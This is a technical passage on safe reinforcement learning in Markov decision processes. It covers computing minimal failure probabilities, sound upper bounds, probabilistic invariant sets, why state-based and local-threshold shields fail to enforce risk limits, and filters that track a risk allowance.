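Let m_k(s) be the lowest probability of failing within k steps. It is easy to compute, because each value depends only on the values for one step fewer:

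- m_0(s) = 1 if s is in F, and 0 otherwise
- m_{k+1}(s) = 1 if s is in F, and min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m_k(s′) otherwise

Abate and colleagues prove that this recursion gives the lowest achievable failure probability. They also give a version that maximises the probability of staying safe, and the two probabilities always add up to 1. The recursion also yields a policy, which is to take the minimising action at each state and step. Such an action always exists if there are finitely many actions.

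In the crossing example, m_1(Slide) = 0.5 and m_2(Ledge) = 0.005, and no values change after that. At the windy site, each step at Base has a one-in-a-million chance of blowing the robot onto Slide. If the robot takes one step a minute and stays at Base for a year (525,600 steps), its probability of crashing is about 23%. The recursion gives a better policy of going back and forth between Base and Edge. Gusts only strike at Base, so this halves the robot's exposure and lowers the crash probability to about 12%. Under this policy, the owner could run the robot for about four weeks with a risk limit of 1%.

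Abate and colleagues apply the method to two rooms that must both stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours while it is 6 °C outside. Only one room can have its heater on at a time, and the controller makes a decision every ten minutes. A command to switch heaters works with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the system either stays as it was or goes into the wrong mode, each with probability 0.1. Gaussian noise also disturbs the temperatures, so no starting point guarantees safety. But the best policy keeps both rooms within bounds with probability at least 0.97 if they start in a region in the middle of the range. The region where this probability is at least 0.5 is much larger and reaches closer to the limits. The best policy hardly changes with time until the last few steps, so a controller that doesn't depend on time would do almost as well.

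A fixed horizon also makes the answer less sensitive to modelling errors. Adding the gust to the original crossing example changes one probability by a millionth. This raises the minimal failure probability at Base by at most 0.0005 over 1,000 steps, but from 0 to 1 over an endless run. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) makes the general point that a bound on the error in one step does not always extend to an infinite horizon.

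### How value iteration understates the risk

The usual way to compute m is value iteration, which applies the recursion repeatedly until the values settle. When it starts from zero, the value after k rounds is exactly m_k, the risk over k steps. In a finite MDP these values rise towards m, so stopping early underestimates the risk.

The error can be large. The policy that crosses forever has a true failure probability of 1. If each round covers a whole crossing, the estimate at Base follows x_{n+1} = 0.005 + 0.995 x_n, with x_0 = 0. So x_n = 1 − 0.995^n, which is only about 0.39 after 100 crossings.

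Many programs stop when the estimates barely change from one round to the next. Here, a program that stopped when the change fell below 0.001 would report about 0.80. Each round removes only 1/200 of the remaining error, so the error is 200 times the next change. It takes about 1,380 rounds to get within 0.001 of the true value.

The same thing can happen when the program looks for the best policy. On the windy site, a program that stops once no value changes by more than one in a million will stop after three rounds and report a failure probability of one in two million at Base, where the true probability is 1. The rarer the failure, the more likely the program is to stop before the values have converged, because each round changes them less.

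According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), no proper stopping rule was known until a few years earlier, and all implementations of model checking (the automatic verification of such models) relied on a best effort with no guarantee. For games in which two players move at the same time, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the only earlier bound on the number of rounds needed. That bound is doubly exponential in the number of states, so it is too large to be useful in practice.

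With infinitely many actions, value iteration may not converge to m, even if it runs forever. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* gives the example of an agent that first picks any whole number above 1 and then counts down, failing when it reaches 1. For any fixed number of steps k, the agent can pick a number large enough to survive, so m_k is 0 at the start. But the agent eventually fails whatever number it picks, so m is 1 there.

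### Bounds that err on the safe side

The standard remedy is to compute an upper bound as well. Interval iteration repeats the same update from two starting points, zero and one, and stops when the two results are close enough. The true value lies between them, and the designer uses the upper bound.

The upper run can get stuck, however. If every state in the crossing example starts at 1, Base stays at 1 forever, because the robot can stay there and the update copies the old value. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the general fix, which is to merge each group of states in which an agent can circulate forever into a single state. For minimal failure probabilities it is enough to set m to 0 on Ω* first. The two runs then meet after two rounds:

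| Round | Ledge, from below | Ledge, from above | Slide, from below | Slide, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the policy that crosses forever, the upper run correctly stays at 1. After 100 crossings the interval is 0.39 to 1, so the designer can see that the lower figure is not yet reliable.

A designer can also check a proposed upper bound directly, wherever it came from. Suppose a function u takes values between 0 and 1, equals 1 on the failure set, and satisfies this inequality at every other state:

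min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) ≤ u(s)

Then u(s) is at least m(s) in every state s. To see why, suppose the agent always takes an action that satisfies the inequality, and each run ends when it fails. The expected value of u never rises. Every failed run contributes 1 to this expected value, so the probability of having failed never exceeds the starting value of u.

Checking a proposed bound takes one pass through the model. For example, suppose someone proposes 0 for Base and Edge, 0.006 for Ledge and 0.51 for Slide. The left-hand side is 0.5 at Slide and 0.01 × 0.51 = 0.0051 at Ledge. Both are below the proposed values, and Base and Edge also pass, so the bound is valid. A proposal of 0.004 for Ledge would fail, as would 0 for Base and Edge on the windy site.

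Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a function an inductive ε-upper bound if it is also within ε of m everywhere. They build their shield on one because a lower bound would give no guarantee. Besides interval iteration, they recommend two algorithms for finding upper bounds:

- Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, run ordinary value iteration, use the result to guess an upper bound, and then prove that the guess is correct. This works well because the lower bound is usually already close to the truth.
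- *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) tracks the probability of having failed within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still open. The total failure probability is at most the first figure plus the second multiplied by the highest risk in any undecided state.

Neither these two nor interval iteration is clearly the fastest overall, according to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

If no useful bound exists for an endless run, the designer can relax the inequality. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe barrier functions, which work like u except that their expected value may rise by up to β at each step. The probability of failing within H steps is then at most the starting value plus βH. On the windy site, the values of m from the original crossing example satisfy this condition with β = 0.0000005. The probability of failing within a year of starting at Base is therefore at most 26%. This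 bound is valid but well above the 12% that the best policy achieves.

### Linear programming

Linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, avoids the stopping problem by solving for all the values at once. For a finite MDP, the program is to maximise Σ x(s) subject to these constraints:

- x(s) = 1 on F and x(s) = 0 on Ω*
- x(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) for every other state s and every action a

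In the crossing example, the constraints are x(Slide) ≤ 0.5 and x(Ledge) ≤ 0.01 x(Slide), so the maximum is at x(Slide) = 0.5 and x(Ledge) = 0.005. If the designer forgot to set x to 0 on Ω*, the solver would return 1 everywhere.

Linear programming can compute failure probabilities in polynomial time, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as inefficient in practice, so most tools use value iteration.

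An unfinished or approximate solution can also understate the risk, because any x that satisfies the constraints without reaching the maximum is too low somewhere. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, prove the corresponding result for a fixed number of steps and continuous states. In their program for the best policy, every candidate that meets the constraints gives at least the true probability of staying safe, so anything short of the optimum is too optimistic. In their program for the worst policy, every such candidate gives at most the true probability, so the error is harmless.

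This matters most for continuous systems, where a solver usually has to approximate. The designer can still use the policy that the program produces, but should separately compute an upper bound on that policy's failure probability.

### Sets that a system can stay in with a given probability

A probabilistic safe set restricts where the agent starts. The agent may later leave the set without breaking the limit, as long as it doesn't fail. For instance, the robot may slip from Ledge onto Slide and still get home.

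In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) study a stricter kind of set. A set Q is a probabilistic controlled invariant set at level p if, from every state in Q, some policy keeps the system inside Q with probability at least p. The requirement may cover N steps or an infinite horizon. Leaving Q counts as a violation even if the next state is harmless.

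To find the largest such set within a given region, Gao and colleagues compute the highest probability of staying in the region from each state, delete the states below p, and repeat until nothing changes. The recomputation is necessary because each deletion leaves the system with less room. With p = 0.995 and an endless run, the crossing example takes three passes:

| Pass | Highest probability of staying in the current set | Deleted |
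|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base 1, Edge 1, Ledge 0.995, Slide 0.5 | Slide |
| 2 | Base 1, Edge 1, Ledge 0.99 | Ledge |
| 3 | Base 1, Edge 1 | none |

The result is {Base, Edge}. The probabilistic safe set for the matching risk limit of 0.005 is {Base, Edge, Ledge}, the set that remains after the first pass. With p = 0.99, Ledge remains after the second pass, and the two kinds of set are the same.

The stricter definition is useful over a fixed number of steps because its guarantee can be renewed. After N successful steps, the system is still in Q, so some policy keeps it there for another N steps with probability at least p. A run of 2N steps therefore succeeds with probability at least p². The guarantee of a probabilistic safe set may not be renewable. For example, Ledge has a failure probability of 0 over one step, but after that step the robot may be on Slide.

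How hard each pass is depends on the horizon and the state space. Gao and colleagues give four algorithms:

| States and actions | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|
| finite | N steps | a linear program in each pass |
| continuous | N steps | a linear program on a grid, with a stricter p to cover the grid error |
| finite | endless | a mixed-integer linear program in each pass |
| continuous | endless | find a set that the system can certainly stay in, then add the states that can enter it in one step with probability at least p |

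A mixed-integer program restricts some variables to whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve in the worst case. Gao and colleagues use one because setting every probability to 0 also solves the equation for the probability of staying safe forever. In a finite MDP, the designer can avoid the mixed-integer program by finding the states where staying safe is certain, fixing their probability at 1, and solving an ordinary linear program for the rest. The grid method doesn't extend to an infinite number of steps because its error bound grows with each step. The method in the last row gives a valid set but not necessarily the largest one.

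One of their examples is a room that must stay between 23 and 28 °C when it is 15 °C outside. Each minute, the controller can raise or lower the temperature by up to 2 °C, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C disturbs it. From any starting temperature in the range, the best policy keeps the room within it for 50 minutes with probability at least 0.98, so the whole range is a 50-step invariant set at that level. In 1,000 simulated runs starting from 23 °C, the average probability of being below 23 °C was 0.015, which is within the permitted 0.02. Renewing the guarantee 28 times extends it to a full day but lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.98^29, or about 0.56.

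### Why an endless guarantee needs a region of certainty

Gao and colleagues prove that a set in which the system can stay forever with positive probability must contain a robustly invariant set, in which the system can stay forever with certainty. In the crossing example, {Base, Edge, Ledge} contains the robustly invariant set {Base, Edge}.

The proof starts with the states from which the system has the highest probability, θ, of staying in the set forever. Under the best action, the probability at such a state is an average of the probabilities at the next states, with any exit from the set counting as 0. None of these probabilities exceeds θ, so the average can equal θ only if the system is certain to move to a state where the probability is also θ. The system can therefore stay among these states forever, so θ must be 1.

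The argument assumes that a best action exists and that some state attains the highest value. Both hold in every finite MDP, but in an infinite one there may be no such state. One example is a machine that, if still working, fails with probability 1/4 on its first day, 1/8 on its second, 1/16 on its third, and so on. It survives forever with probability about 0.58, although every day carries some risk. The chance of surviving forever rises towards 1 as the machine ages but never reaches it, so there is no robustly invariant set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* rules out such cases by requiring continuous dynamics and a compact region, which for ordinary numerical states means one that is bounded and includes its boundary.

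The result implies that if noise can push the state out of a bounded region from anywhere inside it, with at least some fixed positive probability at each step, then every policy eventually fails, as on the windy site. Laurenti and Lahijanian give Gaussian noise as the typical case. Under this condition, the probabilistic safe set for an endless run is empty at every risk limit below 1, and so is every invariant set at a positive level.

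The designer of such a system can state the guarantee for a fixed number of steps, as in the heated room, or assume that the noise is bounded. Gao and colleagues do both in another example, a system with two state variables. For five steps, they use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/30. For an unlimited number of steps, they cut the noise off at 0.05, which is only 1.5 standard deviations. Without the cut-off, the noise would exceed this bound in at least one of the two variables on about a quarter of all steps. The guarantee for unlimited steps therefore depends on whether the real disturbances stay within the bound, which the designer has to establish from knowledge of the physical system.

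## Why a set of states cannot enforce a risk limit

Keeping the agent inside the largest safe set is enough to enforce a risk limit of zero. If the limit is positive, an agent kept inside the probabilistic safe set can still exceed it by taking a permitted risk repeatedly, and choosing a different set of states doesn't prevent this.

### Visiting the same states more often

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an early counterexample. They call a policy safe at level 0.8 if an agent that follows it, and has to turn back at a random time, still gets home with probability at least 0.8. In their example, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats a third action until the agent is stuck forever, which happens with probability one. If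 the designer labels the shared state safe, the second policy gets through. If the designer labels it unsafe, the first policy is ruled out. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety depends on how often an agent visits a state, so designers should define it for policies. (Their other two counterexamples concern uncertain dynamics.)

A designer could avoid the problem in this example by banning the third action, but the crossing example has no such fix. Suppose the risk limit is 1% and the robot crosses a fixed number of times before staying at Base permanently.

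| Number of crossings | Probability of crashing | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | yes |
| 2 | 0.9975% | yes |
| 3 | 1.49% | no |
| 10 | 4.9% | no |
| no end | 100% | no |

The policies with two and three crossings visit the same states and use the same actions there. They differ only in how often.

A filter based on a set of states has to treat "cross" the same way every time the robot is at Edge. If Ledge is in the set, the filter lets the robot cross any number of times. If Ledge is not in the set, the filter blocks even the policies that cross once or twice, which meet the limit. No other set does better, because whether to cross is the only risky decision in the example.

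Adding randomness to the filter doesn't help. Suppose the filter lets each proposed crossing through with probability q. A robot that proposes to cross at every opportunity survives n proposals with probability (1 − 0.005q)^n, which falls to zero as n grows for any q above zero. The filter also sometimes blocks a robot that proposes only one crossing.

A filter that counts crossings and blocks the third would keep the robot within the limit, so memory clearly helps.

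### When earlier choices matter

The past can matter even if the agent never visits a state twice. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a run passes through three states in order. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state, or a cautious action, which always leads to the next state. The third state has only one action, which fails with probability 0.1. The risk limit is 0.2.

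| Choice at the first state | Choice at the second state | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | 0.1 |
| risky | cautious | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| cautious | risky | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

The agent can take one risky action without exceeding the risk limit, but not two. It may therefore take the risky action at the second state only if it did not take one at the first.

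Checking the limit afresh at each state would miss this. At the first state, the risky action leads to a total risk of 0.19 if the agent is cautious afterwards. At the second state, the risky action also leads to a risk of 0.19 from there on. Both figures are below the limit of 0.2, so the filter would allow both actions, and an agent that took both would fail with probability 0.271.

A filter with memory can replace the risky action at the second state if the agent has already taken the risky action at the first. For agents that don't randomise, this filter is both safe and fully permissive, because it changes only the policy that takes both risky actions.

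### Why memory is not enough

However, Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no filter that is both safe and fully permissive, even among filters that remember the whole run.

Their proof for a limit of 0.5 uses an MDP with two branches. From the start, the run goes to Left or Right with probability 0.5 each. In both places the agent can choose a cautious action, which ends the run safely, or a risky action, which is certain to cause failure. Consider three policies:

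| Policy | Probability of failure | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| risky at Left, cautious at Right | 0.5 | yes |
| cautious at Left, risky at Right | 0.5 | yes |
| risky at both | 1 | no |

A fully permissive filter must leave the first and second policies unchanged, so it must allow the risky action at Left and at Right. It therefore also leaves the third policy unchanged, and that policy always fails. Giving the filter memory does not help, because every run that reaches Left has the same history, whatever the policy would have done at Right.

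The argument extends to any limit δ strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of δ/2 and (1 − δ)/2. Suppose the first step leads to Left and Right with probability x each, directly to failure with probability δ − x, and otherwise to a safe end. One risky action then brings the total probability of failure to δ, and two bring it to δ + x. If δ is 0.01, x is 0.005, so one risky action gives a failure probability of 0.01 and two give 0.015.

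The crossing example has the same problem at a limit of 1%. Two crossings carry a risk of 0.9975%, which leaves 0.0025%. A third crossing adds 0.5% in the runs where it happens, so the robot can make one in only about 1 run in 200. Under one policy, the robot crosses a third time only if it slipped onto Slide during the first crossing and recovered, for a total risk of 0.99999%. Under another, it does so only if the first crossing went smoothly and it slipped and recovered during the second, for a total of 0.99998%. Both policies meet the limit. But a filter that leaves both unchanged also allows a policy under which the robot crosses a third time in either case, with a risk of about 1.0025%. This is only slightly over the limit, whereas the risk in the two-branch example is twice the limit.

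The limit applies to the total risk over all branches, but the filter has information only about the branch the current run has taken. Deciding whether to allow a risky action at Left would require information about what the agent would have done at Right. When the risk limit is zero, that information isn't needed, because every branch must be free of risk on its own.

A designer with a finished policy knows what it does on every branch and can compute its failure probability. A filter for a learning agent has to work with whatever policy the agent is using, so it must restrict some branches in advance. In the two-branch example, the filter could reserve the whole risk allowance for Left and always block the risky action at Right. This would be safe, but it would also block a policy that meets the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a filter can enforce the limit if the agent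 also chooses how to divide the permitted risk among the possible next states.

The branches can also come from the agent's own randomness. Suppose the agent in the three-state example tosses a fair coin to choose its first action. It fails with probability 0.1855 if it takes the second risky action only after a risky first action, and 0.19 if it takes it only after a cautious one. If it always takes the second risky action, it fails with probability 0.2305, which is above the limit. The filter with memory described above now changes at least one safe policy, as does any other filter that enforces the limit.

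### Filters with a local risk threshold

Many practical filters nevertheless judge each action separately. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In the notation used so far, this is r(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′). The filter allows an action if

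λ · r(s, a) ≤ m(s),

where m(s) is the risk of the safest action and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With λ = 0.25, an action may be up to four times as risky as the safest one. With λ = 1 the filter allows only the safest actions, and with λ = 0 it allows everything. (Jansen and colleagues write δ for λ, so researchers call these filters δ-shields.)

The comparison is relative because a fixed threshold could leave the agent with no allowed action in states where every action is dangerous. The safest action always passes, so filtering doesn't change the minimal failure probability. But the agent may not choose the safest actions, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still cause failure with high probability.

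They suggest a stricter filter that assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action. It would give a real guarantee, but they warn that it may block too many actions, or even all of them. In the crossing example, the worst behaviour after any action is to cross forever, so this filter would block even "stay".

The relative rule can also be much too strict or much too lax. In the original crossing example, returning from Edge carries no risk, so the filter blocks crossing for any λ above zero. On the windy site, a one-in-a-million gust gives every action a risk of 1 over an endless run, so the filter allows every action, including crossing.

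Jansen and colleagues avoid this extreme by looking only ten steps ahead in their experiments. In the game *Pac-Man*, their filter raised the share of games that a learning agent won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the filter, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. A local filter can thus prevent many failures, but these results don't establish any particular limit on the risk.

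Heck and colleagues show that the relative rule can be wrong about even a single decision. Suppose the risk limit is 1% and λ is 0.25. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and another has a risk of 2%, the filter allows the second action, and no later behaviour can bring the risk back within the limit. If instead the safest action has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.5% with no further danger, the filter blocks the second action even though every policy meets the limit.

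Heck and colleagues also tested these filters in the corridor, power-management and drone tasks described earlier, using the greedy and timid agents and one that chose its actions at random. In all these tasks some policy could avoid failure entirely, so the relative filter allowed no risk and behaved like the classical shield. A variant that limits the difference in risk between an action and the safest one, instead of the ratio, was more permissive but broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. The table gives the failure probabilities for the agents that broke at least one limit.

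| Task and agent | No filter | Filtered, limit 1% | Filtered, limit 5% | Filtered, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 47.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Power management, timid | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Power management, random | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Drone delivery, first version, greedy | 24.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 24.0% |
| Drone delivery, first version, random | 96.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
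| Drone delivery, second version, random | about 100% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

In the power-management task, the filter let almost every action through. No single action looked much worse than the safest one, but together the actions gave the greedy agent a failure probability of 47.9%, almost 48 times the strictest limit. In other cases, such as the greedy agent in the corridor at limits of 5% and 10%, the filter was as strict as the classical shield.

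Researchers still use such filters because they are easy to compute. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a filter that allows an action if the agent can keep its risk over the next h steps below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the filter allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the filter ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

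The filter's effect depends heavily on h, the number of steps it looks ahead. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The threshold was 5%. When the filter looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the final policy's runs were unsafe, the same as without a filter. When it looked ahead at least 100 steps, none were. In another task, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

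Looking further ahead lets the filter detect more distant dangers, but it doesn't limit the total risk from repeated crossings. The filter calculates a 0.5% risk for each crossing whether it looks ahead three steps or three thousand, because it assumes that the robot behaves safely once it is across, so with a threshold of 1% it would approve every crossing.

### Planning under a risk limit

The same dependence on the past affects the algorithms that compute policies. Most rely on Bellman's principle of optimality: after the first step of an optimal policy, the remaining decisions are optimal for the state the agent has reached. An algorithm can then find the best action at each state without tracking how the agent got there.

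*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) discusses a counterexample that Haviv published in 1996. From state i, the run has a 0.5 probability of entering a branch where it fails with probability 0.2. Otherwise it goes to state j, where the agent chooses between a high-cost action and a low-cost one. The risk limit is 0.125.

| Action at j | Cost | Risk for a run that starts at j | Risk for a run that starts at i |
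|---|---|---|---|
| expensive | 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 |
| cheap | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 |

If the run starts at j, both actions at j meet the limit, so the lower-cost one is best. If it starts at i, only the higher-cost action meets the limit. The best action at j depends on where the run starts, so an algorithm that solves for j first and works backwards chooses the wrong action for runs that start at i.

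This can happen when there are several places where a run can end up and never leave. According to Misra and colleagues, research on reinforcement learning with constraints commonly assumes that there aren't several such places. But any task in which the agent can either reach its goal or fail permanently has this structure.

Misra and colleagues propose to restore Bellman's principle by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who sets a penalty for risk at each state. Their method chooses the low-cost action at j, wherever the run started. They argue that an agent at j has no reason to consider a branch it can no longer enter. However, with that action at j, a run from i fails with probability 0.15, which is above the limit. At i, their calculation counts only the 0.1 from the first branch, and at j it counts only the risk from j onwards. Each figure is below 0.125, but the method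 never adds the risks from the two branches.

They also reject an earlier proposal to adjust the constraint as the agent visits new states, arguing that past outcomes should not change a safety guarantee. But keeping the original guarantee requires such an adjustment. At j, the risk can be at most 0.05 if the run started at i, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, but it can be as high as 0.125 if the run started at j.

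An agent that replans as it goes can break the risk limit even if every plan it makes meets the limit. Suppose the crossing robot makes a new plan each time it is at Base, and each plan includes as many certain crossings as a 1% limit allows, which is two. After one crossing the robot is back at Base and plans two more. It never reaches the point in a plan where it would stop, so it eventually crashes with probability one.

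### Safe sets of distributions

A risk limit bounds a probability, so a designer can define the safe set over probability distributions instead of states, as *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee et al., 2023) does. At each step the agent has some probability of being in each state, and the policy turns this distribution into the next one. The designer specifies a set H of acceptable distributions, and a policy is safe if the distribution stays in H forever.

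A limit on whole-run risk fits this form. Crash is permanent, so the probability of being in Crash at step t is the probability of having crashed by then. A 1% limit therefore means that the distribution must give Crash a probability of at most 0.01 at every step.

Akshay and colleagues prove that if some policy keeps the distribution in H, then one that chooses actions using only the current state and the current distribution can too. The agent can compute the distributions in advance from its starting point and its policy, so at run time it needs to know only its current state and the time step. For example, a robot that never starts a crossing after its sixth step will cross at most twice. A filter cannot compute the distributions in advance unless it knows the agent's policy, because they depend on what the agent would do in every possible run.

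Other sets of distributions make greater demands on the policy. Imagine a large fleet of robots at three sites, A, B and C. A robot at A can stay or move to B. Every robot at B moves to C, and each robot at C moves to A or stays with equal probability. Exactly a quarter of the fleet must be at B at all times. Akshay and colleagues show that if three quarters of the robots start at A and one quarter at B, only one policy works:

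| Step | Share at A | Share at B | Share at C | Probability that a robot at A must move to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 4/5 |

The share at A keeps falling towards 1/4, so the probability of moving must keep rising towards 1 without ever reaching it. The policy therefore has to randomise, and no finite memory is enough because the probability must be different at every step.

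Checking such a requirement can also be very hard. Even when there are no actions to choose and H only bounds the probability of a state from above, the problem is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which asks whether a particular entry stays positive in every power of a matrix. When Akshay and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether any algorithm could always decide the Positivity problem. A limit on permanent failure is an easy special case, because the designer only has to compare the limit with the minimal failure probability at the start.

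For harder cases, Akshay and colleagues extend the idea of an invariant set to distributions. They look for a set of distributions that contains the starting one, lies inside H, and is closed under the policy, meaning that one step from any distribution in the set leads to a distribution that is also in the set. They prove that a policy is safe exactly when such a set exists.

Suppose the fleet starts with a third of its robots at each site and must always keep at least a quarter at C. The policy is that every robot at A moves to B. The requirement alone doesn't define a closed set, because if three quarters of the fleet were at A and one quarter at C, only an eighth would be at C one step later. Adding the condition that A never has more robots than C fixes this:

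- After one step, A has half of the robots that were at C. Site C has the other half plus everyone from B, so it has at least as many as A.
- The new share at C is B + C/2. Since the three shares add up to 1, this equals (1 − A)/2 + B/2. A is at most 1/2, because A is no larger than C, so the new share at C is at least 1/4.

Akshay and colleagues automate the search for sets described by linear inequalities. Their first algorithm is guaranteed to find a memoryless policy and a set of the chosen form if they exist. Their second algorithm also covers policies that depend on the current distribution, but it may miss a solution. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024) extends the approach to tasks in which the distribution must also reach a target, such as moving a swarm of robots into a given arrangement without passing through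 unsafe arrangements.

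## Tracking the remaining risk as part of the state

A filter can enforce a risk limit if the agent declares in advance how much risk it will take on each branch. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this declaration part of the decision problem. They pair each state s with a risk allowance q, a number between 0 and 1 that caps the probability of failure from then on. A run starts with q equal to the risk limit. At every step, the agent chooses an action and assigns an allowance to each possible next state.

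### Dividing the allowance

The agent may divide its allowance as it likes, subject to two conditions:

- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current allowance: Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q.
- Every next state receives at least its minimal failure probability: q(s′) ≥ m(s′).

A failure state therefore needs an allowance of 1. In practice, the designer replaces m with an upper bound that passes the one-step check described earlier.

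Suppose the crossing robot starts at Base with an allowance of 0.01. Going out and crossing each have only one possible result, so the robot can carry the full 0.01 to Edge and then to Ledge. At Ledge it has to divide the allowance between Base and Slide:

0.99 × q(Base) + 0.01 × q(Slide) ≤ 0.01

The remaining risk at Slide must be at least 0.5. If the robot assigns exactly 0.5 to Slide, it can assign (0.01 − 0.005) / 0.99, or about 0.00505, to Base. A second crossing leaves (0.00505 − 0.005) / 0.99, or about 0.00005.

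| Position | Allowance | Needed for a certain crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Base, at the start | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Base, after one smooth crossing | 0.00505 | 0.005 |
| Base, after two smooth crossings | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The filter blocks a third crossing. However, the construction also lets the agent randomise, and the first condition then applies to the average over its actions. With a remaining risk of 0.00005, the robot could still cross with a probability of about 1%, since 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005.

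### A safe set in the enlarged state space

A set is again enough to enforce the limit, but it now contains all pairs (s, q) of a state and an allowance with q ≥ m(s). From any such pair, the agent can take the safest action and give each next state s′ an allowance of exactly m(s′), its minimal failure probability, which satisfies both conditions. Every permitted choice leads with certainty to a pair in the set. The set is therefore controlled-invariant, and the filter needs only the current pair and the proposed choice.

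The set includes Crash with an allowance of 1, so staying in it doesn't rule out failure. But staying in the set keeps the probability of failure at or below the starting allowance because the expected allowance never rises, which is also why the one-step check works for upper bounds.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this for every policy that depends only on the current state and allowance. The argument about expected allowances also covers policies with memory and agents that are still learning. The limit applies to each episode separately.

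They also prove that if the filter uses the exact minimal failure probabilities, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much discounted reward as the best policy that meets the limit in the original MDP, even if that policy uses memory. This holds because an agent following any policy that meets the limit can declare that policy's true probability of failing from each next state. These declarations satisfy both conditions, so the filter doesn't intervene.

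If the filter uses upper bounds instead, the best achievable reward approaches that value as the bounds tighten. This result requires some policy to have a failure probability strictly below the limit. Otherwise, a tiny error in the bound at the starting state could push the bound above the limit and leave the agent with no permitted policy.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

No filter that sees only the run so far and the proposed action can be both safe and fully permissive at every limit between 0 and 1. The enlarged MDP also gives the filter the agent's declared risk allowances. In the two-branch example with a limit of 0.5, an agent that wants to take the risky action at Left declares an allowance of 1 for Left and 0 for Right. An agent that prefers to take it at Right declares the reverse. Taking it at both would require an allowance of 1 for each, and their average of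 1 would exceed the limit.

The declaration has to match the agent's plan. If an agent declares an allowance of 1 for Left and 0 for Right, then acts cautiously at Left and proposes the risky action at Right, the filter blocks the risky action even though the policy as a whole meets the limit. A learning agent therefore has to learn how to divide the allowance as well as how to act.

The crossing robot makes the same choice when it decides how much of its risk allowance to give Slide. The table shows three plans for its first crossing, each starting with an allowance of 0.01.

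| Plan after the first crossing | Allowance for Slide | Allowance at Base if the crossing is smooth | Allowance at Base after a slip and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross again only if it was smooth | 0.5 | 0.00505 | 0 |
| Cross once more in either case | 0.5025 | 0.00503 | 0.005 |
| Cross once more if it was smooth, twice more after a slip | 0.50499 | 0.00500 | 0.00998 |

The third plan includes a third crossing on one branch. It leaves almost none of the allowed risk on the smooth branch after the second crossing, so the robot can't also make a third crossing there with certainty.

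### Learning with an allowance

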